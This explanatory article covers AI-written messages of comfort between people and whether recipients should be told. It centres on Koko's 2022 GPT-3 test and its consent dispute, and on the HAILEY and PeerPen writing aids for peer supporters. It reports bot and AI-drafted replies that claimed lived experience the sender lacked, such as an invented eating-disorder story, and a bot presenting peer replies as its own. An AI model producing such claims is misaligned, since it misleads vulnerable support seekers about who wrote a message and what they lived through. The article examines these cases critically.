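# AI-written messages of emotional support between people, and the duty to disclose them

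## Who is involved when an AI writes a message of comfort

People use AI models to write condolence notes, encouraging texts to friends and replies to strangers on mental health forums. The recipient usually assumes the sender wrote the message. For example, a man whose friend's mother has just died opens an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, types two sentences about his friend and the funeral, and asks for a short text. The assistant returns four sentences. He replaces one because it contains "deepest sympathies", a phrase he never uses, then pastes the result into a messaging app and sends it. His friend reads it under the man's name.

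Four parties are involved, and they know very different amounts about the message. The man is the sender, meaning the person in whose name the message goes out, whoever or whatever worded it. He knows what he asked for, what came back and which line he changed. His friend, the recipient, has only the finished text and a name. The platform is the service that carries the message. If the man pasted his text in from elsewhere, the company running the platform has no particular reason to think an AI wrote it. If he used a writing button inside the app, the company may know more about where the words came from than his friend does. The fourth party is the assistant, together with its developer, which decided in advance how the assistant would respond to requests like his. The developer's servers received whatever the man typed about his friend, but the developer ordinarily can't learn whether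 he sent the draft or how his friend reacted.

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, call an arrangement like this a "covert triad". They collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships, and found many in which one partner was involving an AI while the other believed the relationship included only the two of them. They acknowledge that their search terms leaned towards trouble and discovery, so the collection can't show how common hidden use is. A recipient may also suspect that an AI was involved without being sure. In Bustle's *Out Of Ctrl*, a woman named Ella got a text from a friend on the anniversary of her grandmother's death and concluded from the dashes and "robotic" phrasing that an AI had written it.

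### What the AI contributes

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI writes, changes or suggests part of a message on the sender's behalf. The concept comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), which excludes conversations with systems such as Siri that represent no other person. It therefore doesn't cover someone who knowingly confides in a chatbot. Of the paper's dimensions for classifying AI-mediated communication, the two that matter most for messages of comfort are how much of the message the AI changes and how far it operates without the sender's supervision. This section distinguishes five forms of help.

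| Form | What the AI does | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Fixes spelling and grammar | Writes the message |
| Revising | Suggests changes to a message that already exists | Writes first, then takes or refuses each change |
| Drafting | Writes a complete message | Accepts, edits or rejects it |
| Advising | Suggests what to say or what to avoid | Writes every word |
| Replying without review | Writes the message and sends it | Sets the system up, and may never see the message |

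The man with the bereaved friend used AI for drafting. Advising is harder to classify. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, treat it as a separate practice, "AI-guided communication", because the person keeps control of the wording. A typical user asks whether to apologise after an argument or stand firm, and then writes the message alone. Many of the 26 young adults they interviewed saw this as a way of taking care over a relationship. But all 26 had asked an AI for such advice, and the people who received their messages might see it differently.

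Wang and Luppi instead consider an AI an instrument when it only fixes spelling or offers synonyms, and a third party once it interprets the other person, weighs up the situation and proposes what to say and why. By that standard, an AI that gives advice can be more involved than one that does a fair amount of rewording. A recipient might therefore care both about who chose the words and about who did the thinking behind them, and the five forms rank differently on the two.

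The line between drafting and replying without review is also less clear than it looks in the table. A volunteer who glances at each draft for a second before pressing "send" has reviewed it only formally.

### Older ways of borrowing words

People had help with such messages long before AI, and both defenders and critics of using AI cite these precedents. Greeting cards supply printed verses, and the recipient can see that the sender didn't write them. Speechwriters draft statements for politicians and executives, including condolences, and audiences broadly know this. When a friend reads over a difficult letter or dictates half of it, the recipient usually doesn't know.

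All of these helpers take on what Wang and Luppi call "articulation labor", the work of turning a feeling into language that another person can receive. Wang and Luppi separate this from the work of having the feeling. A helper can find sentences for the man but can't grieve on his behalf. Users in their collection often drew the same distinction, and one compared AI help to choosing a nice card. Wang and Luppi regard the scale and speed of the delegation as new, along with how easy it is to conceal and the fact that the helper is a system owned by a company. Whether those differences change what a sender owes the recipient is a moral question that the comparison can't settle by itself.

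### Comfort from strangers on peer-support platforms

On a peer-support platform, people in distress write to others who have been through something similar. *Online peer support for people with dementia* adopts a definition by Fortuna and colleagues that requires lived experience on the supporter's side and mutual agreement between the two people. *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists TalkLife, 7Cups and mental health forums on Reddit as examples. The sender is a peer supporter, a volunteer without professional standing, and the recipient is a support seeker who has usually never met them. The platform has a much larger role than a messaging app does, because it writes the community's rules, employs or appoints moderators, and decides whether to put an AI button next to the reply box.

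Part of what these services offer is a reply written by a person. Kim and colleagues write that peer support gets much of its value from the fact that someone chose to respond, so a reply conveys attention and effort as well as its content. Shared experience adds to that value. Lindroos Cermakova, Semino and colleagues (2025), in *‘In my experience …’*, searched 146,388 posts from two British forums for the ways members talk about experience. Members who responded to someone else's story typically thanked the writer and told a story of their own, and some wrote that they now felt less alone. In interviews for *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), people with chronic illnesses said that an AI could tell them an experience was common, but that part of the meaning of another patient's account came from believing the patient had lived it.

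*The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People* (Cliffe, Biddle and colleagues, 2025) describes showing 12 users of Tellmi, a British support app for ages 11 to 25, a prototype in which AI appeared to recommend helpful articles. All 12 liked that use, but several said that contact with other people mattered more. One remarked that "it means a lot more for people to connect with human beings than AI". The group was small and had already chosen a peer community, and the researchers did not ask about human replies that an AI had helped to write.

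Peer support is valuable partly because someone chose to answer and partly because that person has been through something similar. A volunteer who sends an AI draft has still chosen to answer, at least if they read the post. But the draft may misrepresent their experience. If it falsely says "I went through this too", the recipient will be misled unless the volunteer notices the line and deletes it.

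### Why wording can be evidence of care

A signal is an observable act from which others infer what a person feels or intends. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) lists effort, authorship, intention and care among the things that messages signal. Effort can signal care because it takes time and attention, which people who care are more willing to give. In an invented example, nine in ten friends who care would spend twenty minutes on a condolence text, and three in ten who don't much care would do so out of duty. Receiving the text then multiplies the odds that the sender cares by three (0.9 divided by 0.3). If an assistant cuts the work to twenty seconds, perhaps 95% of the caring friends and 80% of the others send a text, and the multiplier drops to about 1.2. A recipient who began at even odds should end up 75% confident that the sender cares if the text took twenty minutes,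 and 54% confident if it took twenty seconds. A bereaved friend who doesn't know about the assistant will reason as if the text took twenty minutes.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine a message from a friend and rate, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate that way. Dividing the warm-person rating by the sum of the two gives a score for how strongly the message indicates warmth, where 0.5 means it indicates neither warmth nor coldness. A label disclosing AI help made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and a message of blame weaker evidence of coldness. This suggests that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence about the sender, rather than simply judging the sender more harshly for using AI.

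Their proposed explanation, which differs slightly from the one about effort, is that people expect a warm person to find warm words easily, so needing help looks like a sign of less warmth. Both explanations lead to the same judgment of someone who writes a fluent note alone. But a friend who struggles for an hour over three clumsy sentences looks devoted if people judge by effort, and perhaps slightly less warm if they judge by how easily the words come.

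People can also show effort in ways other than wording, such as remembering the date of the funeral and attending it. The man probably took ten seconds to replace one sentence, but the new sentence drew on years of knowing his friend, who can't tell which sentence it was.

### What "disclosure" can mean

Disclosure here means telling the recipient that AI took part in writing the message. People who agree that a message needs disclosure may still mean quite different things by it.

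The man could disclose the AI's help himself, the platform could label the message, or the developer could have the assistant suggest a line about it in the draft. A friend who admits "I couldn't find the words, so I got some help" explains why he used the AI, which an automatic label doesn't do.

The timing of disclosure also matters. A recipient who is told before the message arrives that an AI is involved can say they would rather have a phone call. One who is told in a note attached to the message can weigh the words as they read. Telling them afterwards can only correct a belief they have already formed, possibly after they have written back in gratitude.

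Disclosures also vary in how much detail they give. The label that Khadpe and colleagues tested said that AI had helped with "parts of this message", which could mean that it had corrected a comma or drafted nearly the whole message. Hancock and colleagues ask whether it is enough to disclose that a system was used, or whether people also need to know what it was meant to achieve. They think some uses need no disclosure, since it would be absurd to announce that software had auto-corrected a text. They also cite legal scholars' concern that broad disclosure rules could burden people who rely on such tools because of a disability.

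A platform might instead state in its terms that "supporters may use AI tools when replying." Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the decision it has to inform. The notice helps someone deciding whether to join, but it does little for a support seeker wondering whether a person wrote a particular reply, because it discloses only that supporters may use AI, not whether one did for that message.

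Some evidence suggests that people want the more specific kind of disclosure. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* reports interviews about short supportive messages that health services send to young people at risk. One participant wanted it to be very clear when a message came from an AI, and compared hiding this to putting up "a cutout instead of having a real human being talk to you". The comparison describes an AI replacing a person altogether, so it applies less to a friend who asked an AI for a draft and changed a line.

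### What informed consent requires

Informed consent requires more than disclosure. The person must be told what will happen in terms they can follow, be free to refuse, and agree. *Insights and Recommendations From Moderators and Community Members* (Jones, Lavelle and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers obtained consent for a trial of an online peer support community for people with long-term illnesses. They asked for consent at the eligibility screening, at enrolment and again before any interview, and began each interview by reminding participants that they could withdraw or decline any question.

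The two forums that Lindroos Cermakova and colleagues studied illustrate a weaker and a stronger form of consent. On one, a public site, the researchers posted a notice and let members email to have their posts removed, so silence counted as permission. On the other, members could agree or decline when they signed up and could use the forum either way. Both forums were asking about research data, but a platform introducing AI-assisted replies has the same two options. It can announce the change and let people opt out, or it can ask each support seeker and still provide human help to those who decline. Volunteers and clinicians quoted in *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* particularly cared about the ability to refuse. They thought people who text a crisis line should know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI so that they can choose to stop.

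Formal consent matters more when an organisation tries something out on people in distress than when someone texts a grieving friend, where nobody asks for it and most friends would find it bizarre. This is why consent became an issue for Koko, a peer-support service that let volunteers answer with drafts from the language model GPT-3.

Sharing the recipient's own words with an AI requires their permission too. The man told a company about his friend's loss, and a peer supporter who wants a good draft may paste in a stranger's entire post about self-harm. Wang and Luppi think consent is most at stake here, because the other person's messages go to a third party they didn't choose. Kim and colleagues also worry about sensitive posts leaving the forum, and give this as a reason to build AI help into the platform itself. A disclosure note on the finished reply comes too late to help, because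 the support seeker's post has already gone to the developer.

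## Koko's use of GPT-3 in peer support

Koko is a nonprofit whose users, most of them adolescents, send each other short anonymous messages of support. For a few days in October 2022, it let its volunteers answer people in distress with drafts from OpenAI's GPT-3. When its co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter three months later, many readers concluded that thousands of vulnerable people had received AI-written messages without knowing it. Morris says the messages carried a notice. The dispute is hard to settle because almost everything known about the test comes from him.

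### How Koko connects people

Morris got the idea for Koko from Stack Overflow, a website where strangers answer programmers' questions for free. According to MIT Media Lab's *He sold his mental health startup to Airbnb*, he fell behind as a graduate student while struggling with depression, and caught up largely thanks to the help he got on the site. He wondered whether strangers could help each other with mental health in the same way, and began building a platform in 2015. He later sold the company to Airbnb and relaunched Koko as a nonprofit.

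*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes how Koko's users exchange brief messages rather than hold conversations as forum members do. A support seeker describes a stressful situation and their negative thoughts about it in at most 950 characters. A chatbot called Kokobot passes the post to users who have offered to help and returns their replies, which can be up to 600 characters long. Posts and replies both averaged about 220 characters, or roughly 40 words. Koko teaches its users to reply with acceptance and a more hopeful way of seeing the problem. The exchange ends when the support seeker marks each reply "good", "ok" or "bad".

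Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's bot on the chat service Discord starts with multiple-choice questions. It then shows a few sentences written by the person to an anonymous stranger, who can reply and is often seeking support too. When a journalist tried the service for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), the bot recorded a problem, then asked the journalist to help someone else while waiting for replies. It offered a menu of openings, including "I've been there" and "Sorry to hear this :(", and asked for a few more sentences to make the message personal.

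Even without GPT-3, Koko's software supplied some of the words, and one of the stock openings claimed a shared experience that the volunteer might not have had. Vice ran its trial in January 2023, after Koko had withdrawn the GPT-3 feature, so the menu of openings may have been different the previous October. But messages sent on Koko without an AI draft weren't necessarily written from scratch.

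### An earlier test with recycled replies

For a month in 2016, before Koko used GPT-3, its Kokobot automatically answered some posts with replies that peers had written to other people. Morris and colleagues built an archive of 72,785 posts and 339,983 replies, excluding replies that recipients had rated "bad" and anything that Koko's moderation system had quarantined.

When a new post arrived, a search engine found old posts that shared its most distinctive words, those frequent in the post but rare elsewhere. A second program then estimated how close each old post was in meaning to the new one. It used a model that represents words as points in space, with related words near each other, so two posts could match even if they had few words in common. If an old post was close enough, the bot sent one of the well-rated replies to it. The researchers set the cut-off so that about one new post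 in ten would get a match.

The bot presented the reply as its own idea, and the researchers didn't tell users that a person had written it. The usual worry about AI-written comfort is the reverse, that people will present a machine's words as their own.

In the study, 37,169 users rated 3,770 replies from the bot and 43,596 from peers. Recipients marked 79.2% of the bot's replies "good" or "ok", but they were significantly more likely to call a peer's reply "good". That comparison can't show whether people minded getting replies from a bot, because the bot's replies were also worse. Some addressed a man as a woman. Others contained invented personal stories, including one that mentioned struggling with an eating disorder.

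A controlled experiment in January 2018 tested whether users rated peer-written replies lower when a bot took credit for them. All 1,284 participants were new users who received replies written by peers. Two thirds were told that someone had replied to their post. For the other third, the bot presented the first reply as its own, saying "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Users rated 60.6% of the replies "good" when the bot credited a peer (510 of 842) and 51.6% when it credited itself (227 of 440), a difference of nine percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 15). The paper's abstract gives a p-value of .02, while its results section gives one below .01. The reported test statistic corresponds to a value just under .01.

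This is a label effect, the change in a recipient's response when the same words are attributed to an AI instead of a person. Later laboratory experiments have measured it more carefully, but Koko's version has the advantage that real support seekers rated replies to their own problems. Its main weakness is that the two introductions differed in more than the source they named. A bot that apologises for still learning gives people reason to expect a poor answer, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that its tone may have influenced the ratings. They also could not check whether users believed the introduction. Even with the apology, about half of the users rated the reply "good".

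Morris and colleagues suggested that the effort behind a supportive reply may matter as much as its content, and that a machine's empathy might always seem inauthentic because machines have no lived experience. Morris returned to both ideas when he explained why he had withdrawn GPT-3.

### The GPT-3 "co-pilot"

In October 2022 Koko gave volunteers the option of asking Kokobot for a reply. GPT-3 wrote a draft, which the volunteer could edit, send unchanged or reject, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Despite the headline, Koko used GPT-3, an earlier model related to the one behind ChatGPT. Morris called this a "co-pilot" approach, with people supervising the AI as needed. In a demonstration video that Vice describes, he asks for a response to a short post by someone having a hard time and praises the result as articulate and quick.

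Morris published the results on 6 January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* (Morris, 2023). He wrote that Koko had used the method on about 30,000 messages. He also reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote on their own (p < .001), and that response times fell by 50%, to well under a minute.

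Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature quickly. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," Morris wrote. He argued that "I understand" sounds inauthentic from a machine that hasn't lived through anything, and that a reply generated in three seconds feels worth little, however elegant it is. He compared it to an e-card, which people may value less than a paper card with the same words because nobody had to go to a shop for it and post it.

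### Who knew about the AI

The trouble came from a sentence in the thread where Morris said the approach stopped working after people found out that a machine had helped write the messages. Coming after the sentence about high ratings, this seemed to describe recipients who liked the messages but changed their minds when they found out where they came from, and Edwards read it that way. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that recipients apparently had no warning.

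Morris corrected this reading in stages. On 7 January he tweeted that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that the feature was "opt-in" and that everyone knew about it while it was live. He then told Vice that recipients had known from the start, because their messages included the words "written in collaboration with kokobot" and Koko had introduced the concept when they joined. He told Gizmodo that by the "people" who learned about the machine he meant himself and his team. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his account of the notice.

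Later reports don't entirely agree with that explanation. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health* (2023) reported that Morris had been referring to the peer supporters. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* mentions the notice, but also says Koko's leaders found that users could often recognise the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. If volunteers or recipients turned against the drafts, the sentence is evidence of how Koko's users reacted, but if only Morris and his colleagues did, it is evidence only of the staff's taste.

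Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Morris's later explanations. The demonstration video shows a volunteer choosing a GPT-3 draft, and the original thread is public. Vice and Edwards both quote the introduction to Koko's Discord server, which promised that Koko "connects you with real people who truly get you". Morris is the only source for the claims that the notice appeared on the AI-assisted messages, that new users heard about the bot's role, and that everyone knew. Gizmodo, Vice and New Scientist all attribute the notice to him, and none of them quotes a user who received one.

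Even if the notice appeared every time, its wording was unclear. Kokobot already greeted users, asked them questions and carried every message between them, so a recipient could easily take "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" to mean that the bot had guided a volunteer through the usual steps. The phrase does not indicate that a language model might have written the whole reply, or that a volunteer might have sent it unchanged. *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (Grohol, 2023) calls the notice cryptic and asks how anyone could have opted out.

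"Opt-in" fairly describes the volunteers, who chose whether to ask for a draft. Recipients had less choice. Morris told Vice that they could decide whether to read a message with the notice, so a support seeker who didn't want help from an AI could avoid it only by leaving a reply unread, after describing the problem and waiting for an answer.

### The dispute over consent

Many early critics asked why Koko had not obtained informed consent or gone to an institutional review board (IRB), an independent panel that reviews planned studies on people. Gizmodo reports that the test neither needed nor received an IRB's approval.

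In a tweet that Edwards quotes, Morris said the test "would be exempt" from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) relays a longer defence he gave to Business Insider. He said that everyone consents when they start using Koko, and that this was a product feature, not a university study. Even as a university study, he said, it would have been exempt, because it added no risk, deceived nobody and collected no identifying details such as email addresses or usernames. He added that earlier Koko research had been exempt too.

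The main US rules on research with human subjects, set out in the federal regulation 45 CFR part 46, generally require informed consent and review by an IRB, although a board can waive consent in some cases and certain low-risk studies are exempt. Articles by Edwards and Gizmodo initially overstated the law's scope, and both now carry corrections. Edwards's correction says that the regulation applies only to federal research projects. Koko is a private organisation, and in Kantor (2025), *We have to reach young people where they are*, Morris described its income as philanthropy and fees from partner platforms. The regulation therefore probably didn't apply to Koko.

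If so, Koko didn't need an exemption, and Morris's claim is about what would have happened at a university. That claim is doubtful. The regulation defines research by its aim of contributing to general knowledge, so plans to publish are relevant to whether a project counts as research in the first place. Morris did share his results publicly, and told Gizmodo he had done so to help people think more carefully about the technology. He also didn't specify which exemption he meant. The regulation's exemption for harmless behavioural interventions covers only adults who agree beforehand, and according to New Scientist, Koko has said that most of its users were adolescents.

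The 2018 study is also a weak precedent, if it was part of the earlier research Morris meant. Its participants had accepted a user agreement saying that Koko might share usage data for research, which is different from agreeing to let a bot give them false information about who wrote a message of support.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told Business Insider that using the technology without informing users was "grossly unethical". Luke Stark of Western University made a charge of deception in Vice. Both criticisms depend partly on the first reading of the thread, and they weaken if recipients did see a notice at the end of the message. Such a notice doesn't address Caplan's other two points, that no professional body had verified that the method worked or set out its risks, and that any experiment involving people with mental illness needs close ethical review before,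 during and after it.

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, argued in Gizmodo that anyone departing from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. He pointed out that Koko's volunteers lacked the training that makes peer support effective, and thought AI would make the problem worse. Morris claimed that people were supervising the AI, but an untrained teenager may not recognise a draft that sounds kind but gives bad advice. The linguist Emily Bender asked Vice who would be accountable in that case, and whether Koko was shifting responsibility onto the community members who chose to use the AI.

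The best defense of Koko is that the test changed little. Untrained volunteers were already answering strangers, and the bot was already involved in every exchange. A tool that helped volunteers write kinder messages faster might have left support seekers better off, and companies constantly change their products without asking an IRB. This argument would be stronger if Koko had measured whether anyone came to harm, but Grohol doubts that Koko did so. He also recalls a similar complaint in January 2017, when Koko released Kokobot on two Reddit forums without warning and users objected to a bot analysing their posts.

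A second Koko study suggests that ethical review wouldn't necessarily have led to fuller consent. Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) summarises the reports about it from that March. In August and September 2022, Koko directed people aged 18 to 25 to a chatbot after they used words such as "depression" on Discord, Tumblr and other platforms. It randomly assigned them either a typical crisis response, such as a hotline number, or a one-minute exercise. They didn't know they were test subjects.

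In this case, researchers at Stony Brook University did consult their IRB. It decided that their part was not human subjects research, because Koko had recruited the participants and collected the data, and the university team only analysed it. The participants had accepted Koko's privacy policy and terms of service. Morris argued that asking for further consent at that moment would have driven many of them away from help. The study didn't involve AI-written messages between people, but it exposed the same gap in oversight, because the university's board didn't treat the experiment as the university's and no comparable board had authority over Koko.

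### What the published figures can show

Morris's thread gives a p-value for the ratings but not the share of each kind of message that recipients called "good", so the improvement could have been large or barely noticeable. With this many messages, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For example, if Koko had 30,000 independent ratings for each kind of message and recipients called 60% of the unaided replies "good", a gap of about 1.3 percentage points would give a p-value below .001. The label effect in Koko's 2018 experiment was about seven times that size.

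The ratings probably weren't independent. If the 4,000 people were all recipients, each received seven or eight AI-assisted messages on average, and one generous or irritable person could have rated many of them. A test that treats each rating as independent would then overstate the certainty of the result.

It's also unclear what caused the difference. Volunteers decided when to use the AI, and nothing in the thread suggests that Koko assigned it at random. Perhaps the more conscientious volunteers used it more, or people used it mainly for easy posts. Volunteers could also discard bad AI drafts, while nobody screened the unaided replies that way. Random assignment would have helped with these problems, and researchers used it to test HAILEY, another AI writing aid for peer supporters. Koko didn't report how many drafts volunteers rejected or how heavily they edited the ones they sent, so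 "supervised by humans" could mean anything from careful rewriting to approving a draft with a click.

The figure for response times is easier to interpret, but it also lacks a definition. If it measures how long volunteers took to write, a 50% fall to under a minute means that they previously spent less than two minutes on a reply and that the AI saved them less than a minute each time. A recipient who valued the reply as a sign of effort therefore lost fairly little of the volunteer's time, although a volunteer can put real thought into 90 seconds of typing. If the figure measures how long support seekers waited, it shows that help came sooner but gives little information about effort.

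The published ratings are hard to reconcile with the reason for withdrawal, because they contain no sign that the messages stopped working once recipients knew about the AI. On Morris's corrected account, recipients could see the notice and still preferred the AI-assisted messages. The notice may not have put them off, or better wording may have more than made up for it, or few of them may have noticed or understood it.

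Morris told Vice that, over time, he began to recognise which messages volunteers had sent largely unedited, and that this changed the dynamic for him. He told Gizmodo that the replies became formulaic and "felt kind of sterile". He had read a lot of them, so this is a reasonable observation, and a support seeker who got several in a week might have come to feel the same. But it's an impression Morris was already inclined to form. The thread repeats the 2018 paper's points about effort and lived experience, and both end with the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning that a machine may begin as a solution and end up a usurper. The thread is better evidence of why Morris withdrew the feature than of how recipients felt about it.

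### Koko after the test

Edwards reports that by 9 January 2023, Morris had published a response saying that Koko's clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". Grohol took this as a sign that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The members he lists include Stephen Schueller, a co-author of the 2018 study, and Fraser Kelton, who worked on products at OpenAI. Morris told Gizmodo that whether work like this outside universities should go through an IRB was an important question for the whole industry.

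Koko has since put much of its effort into short self-guided courses. In his October 2025 interview with Kantor, Morris described cutting programmes that usually take 30 minutes down to about 10, on topics such as managing stress and making a safety plan. He said one had outperformed its competitors on 10 of 12 measures in a trial with roughly 8,000 people. When Kantor asked what Koko had tried that didn't work, Morris talked about depending too heavily on individual platforms and about disappointing results in India. The published interview, which is edited and condensed, doesn't mention the GPT-3 test.

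Koko has continued to work with AI companies. An undated Stanford Law School biography, *Robert Morris*, describes Koko's services as "AI-based digital interventions" and lists OpenAI among the platforms Koko has worked with. Morris told Kantor that Koko was starting partnerships with language-model and companion-chatbot services to direct their struggling users to evidence-based help.

Shay (2026), in *Opening a door to mental-health help online*, reports that young people in nearly 200 countries can use Koko, and that they still send each other brief anonymous messages through WhatsApp, Discord and Telegram. Koko now has an external ethics advisory board. Such a board can fill part of the gap in oversight that the GPT-3 test exposed, but how much depends on whether it reviews experiments before they start and can stop them, as an IRB can.

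## HAILEY and PeerPen, two writing aids for peer supporters

Morris's thread couldn't show whether GPT-3 had improved Koko's replies, because volunteers decided when to use it. *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 23 January 2023) reported a trial that assigned AI help at random. The tool it tested, HAILEY, suggests changes to a reply while a peer supporter is writing it. PeerPen, which followed in September 2026, can also draft the whole reply.

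### How HAILEY works

In the paper's main example, a support seeker posts that their job is getting more stressful every day, and a supporter starts a reply with "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter clicks the offer of help above the text box, HAILEY uses the post and the unfinished reply to suggest two kinds of edit. A "Replace" button swaps "Don't worry!" for "It must be a real struggle!", and an "Insert" button adds "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either edit, reword it, load alternatives or ignore the suggestions.

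Tim Althoff, the senior author, said in UW News' *AI can help people be more empathetic about mental health* (2023) that his team trained the model to make the smallest possible changes. But peer replies are often so short that a small change makes up most of the message. If the supporter in the example accepts both edits, only "I'm there for you" will be in their own words. Supporters can also click the prompt while the box is empty, and HAILEY will then draft the reply.

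The suggestions come from PARTNER, a model adapted from GPT-2, now several generations old. The researchers first had people label 10,000 TalkLife replies for empathy, and used the labels to train a separate model that scores a reply from 0 to 6. The score reflects how strongly the reply expresses an emotional reaction ("I feel sorry for you"), shows understanding ("This must be terrifying") and asks about the person's feelings ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). They then trained PARTNER by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for edits that raised the empathy score while keeping the reply fluent, coherent and relevant to the post.

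### The trial with TalkLife supporters

Between April and September 2021, the researchers recruited 300 people through a pop-up that appeared after they posted a reply on TalkLife. They randomly assigned 139 to use HAILEY and 161 to write in an empty text box. Both groups first had a short lesson on empathy, so the trial measured what live suggestions add to basic training. Each participant then answered ten old TalkLife posts, chosen after a filter removed those about suicide and self-harm.

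No real support seeker received any of the replies. The posts dated from 2012 to 2020, the trial ran on a separate site that looked like TalkLife, and the researchers promised in the consent form that the replies would not go online. Unlike Koko, the researchers submitted their plan to a university's institutional review board, which judged it exempt. They thought it ethically risky to ask support seekers for ratings, so they measured the empathy expressed in each reply and could not measure whether the person who wrote the post would have felt understood.

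For the first measure, 50 other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies to the same post. They rated the HAILEY-assisted reply more empathic in 46.9% of comparisons, the unaided reply in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Excluding ties, they chose the assisted reply about 56% of the time. The second measure, the automatic score, averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. This difference of 0.29 points on a six-point scale is the 19.6% gain reported in the paper's abstract.

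The human comparisons deserve more weight because PARTNER was trained to raise the score used in the second measure. A side experiment suggests that this score can be misleading. Another 30 supporters could see the empathy score of their own reply but got no suggested wording. Their replies scored 2.24 on average, well above those of HAILEY's group, but readers preferred them less often (37.9% against 47.8%).

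HAILEY seemed to help most when people found the writing hard. Among the 91 participants who said afterwards that they had struggled, the average score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, a difference of 38.9%. For everyone else, the difference was 11.9%. However, HAILEY may have affected who reported struggling. Its suggestions might have made the task easy for some people who would have struggled alone, so the strugglers in the two groups may not be comparable. Experience is a better basis for comparison because participants reported it before they started. Scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY among the 95 participants with no experience of peer support and 12.5% higher among the others, so novices do seem to benefit more.

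### Whether people did better than the AI alone

Althoff told UW News that people and AI working together did better than either alone. The supplement to the preprint, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), supports this only in part. It includes replies that PARTNER wrote with no human involvement. Readers preferred these to unaided human replies on empathy 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% for HAILEY-assisted replies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

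The collaboration did much better on authenticity, which the researchers measured by asking readers whether a person or a computer had written each reply. Readers thought a person had written 69.6% of the unaided replies, 65.4% of the assisted ones and 36.5% of PARTNER's own. A reply is "authentic" in this sense if readers can't tell that an AI helped. That is a reasonable test of natural writing, but anyone who thinks recipients should know about the AI could see the same result as a warning. GPT-2 wrote poorly by current standards, so readers would probably find it much harder to pick out a current model's replies.

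### How supporters used the suggestions

Sharma and colleagues could classify how 116 of the 139 people with access to HAILEY used it. Of these, 26 never asked for suggestions, 7 asked once, 65 asked often and 18 asked for every post. Among the 65 frequent users, 42 mostly inserted the suggestions directly into their replies with a click, 12 put the ideas into their own words and 11 used none of them. Only three people asked for suggestions on every post and always used them, and the researchers conclude that supporters didn't rely on HAILEY too much.

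This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Althoff's example of how supporters avoided over-reliance was that they used suggestions indirectly, as "broader inspiration", but among frequent users, direct clicking was more than three times as common as indirect use. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes on average, too short for a habit to form. On the other hand, the instructions "strongly recommended" always checking the suggestions, which may have led people to use HAILEY more than they would have at home.

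Some who avoided the tool objected that, as one wrote, "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". For the post about the stressful job, one possible insertion was "I know how difficult things can be at work". The empathy lesson also included a model reply with the line "I feel the same." Like Koko's stock opening "I've been there", these lines risk being false.

### PeerPen and who supplies the message

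PeerPen adds two buttons to a copy of Reddit's comment box. "Generate" drafts a complete reply, and "Improve" suggests separate replacements and insertions, much as HAILEY does. Kim and colleagues asked 15 people in the United States, all with experience of online mental health communities, to reply to four or five real posts each in this simulation and talk through what they were doing. None of the replies were posted to Reddit. Eight participants said they were mainly observers and seldom replied to posts because they were uncomfortable writing supportive messages.

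Some of these observers said they would reply more often with PeerPen. One had been "scared that I'm gonna say the wrong thing" and liked having something to start from. If a tool like this brings replies to posts that would otherwise get none, comparing assisted replies with unaided ones does not measure that benefit.

Participants still wanted to start the message themselves. One who wrote first and then used "Improve" called the result "about a 50-50 effort". Two others felt they had spent the session cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them said it would have been better to write something first and let PeerPen tidy it. Kim and colleagues conclude that people's sense of authorship depended less on how many words the AI supplied than on who decided what to say and which changes to keep.

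Participants had several reasons for this preference. Two said they would normally draw on their own experience to relate to a poster, which PeerPen couldn't do for them. Another worried about losing the thinking that goes into a reply, such as asking oneself "How would I want to be treated in this situation?" For some, using AI to answer someone in crisis felt fake however good the reply was, and one called it "cheating the system".

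The worry about lost thinking is the most important of these for the recipient. Kim and colleagues distinguish the effort of finding words from the effort of attending to the other person. Less effort finding words helps a nervous volunteer, but less effort attending takes away part of what the recipient values. A full draft can remove both, since a volunteer can post it after barely reading the original message. Revising the volunteer's own text gives some protection because the volunteer has to write something first. Neither study measured how carefully supporters read the posts, so this advantage is plausible but untested.

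### What supporters expect recipients to feel

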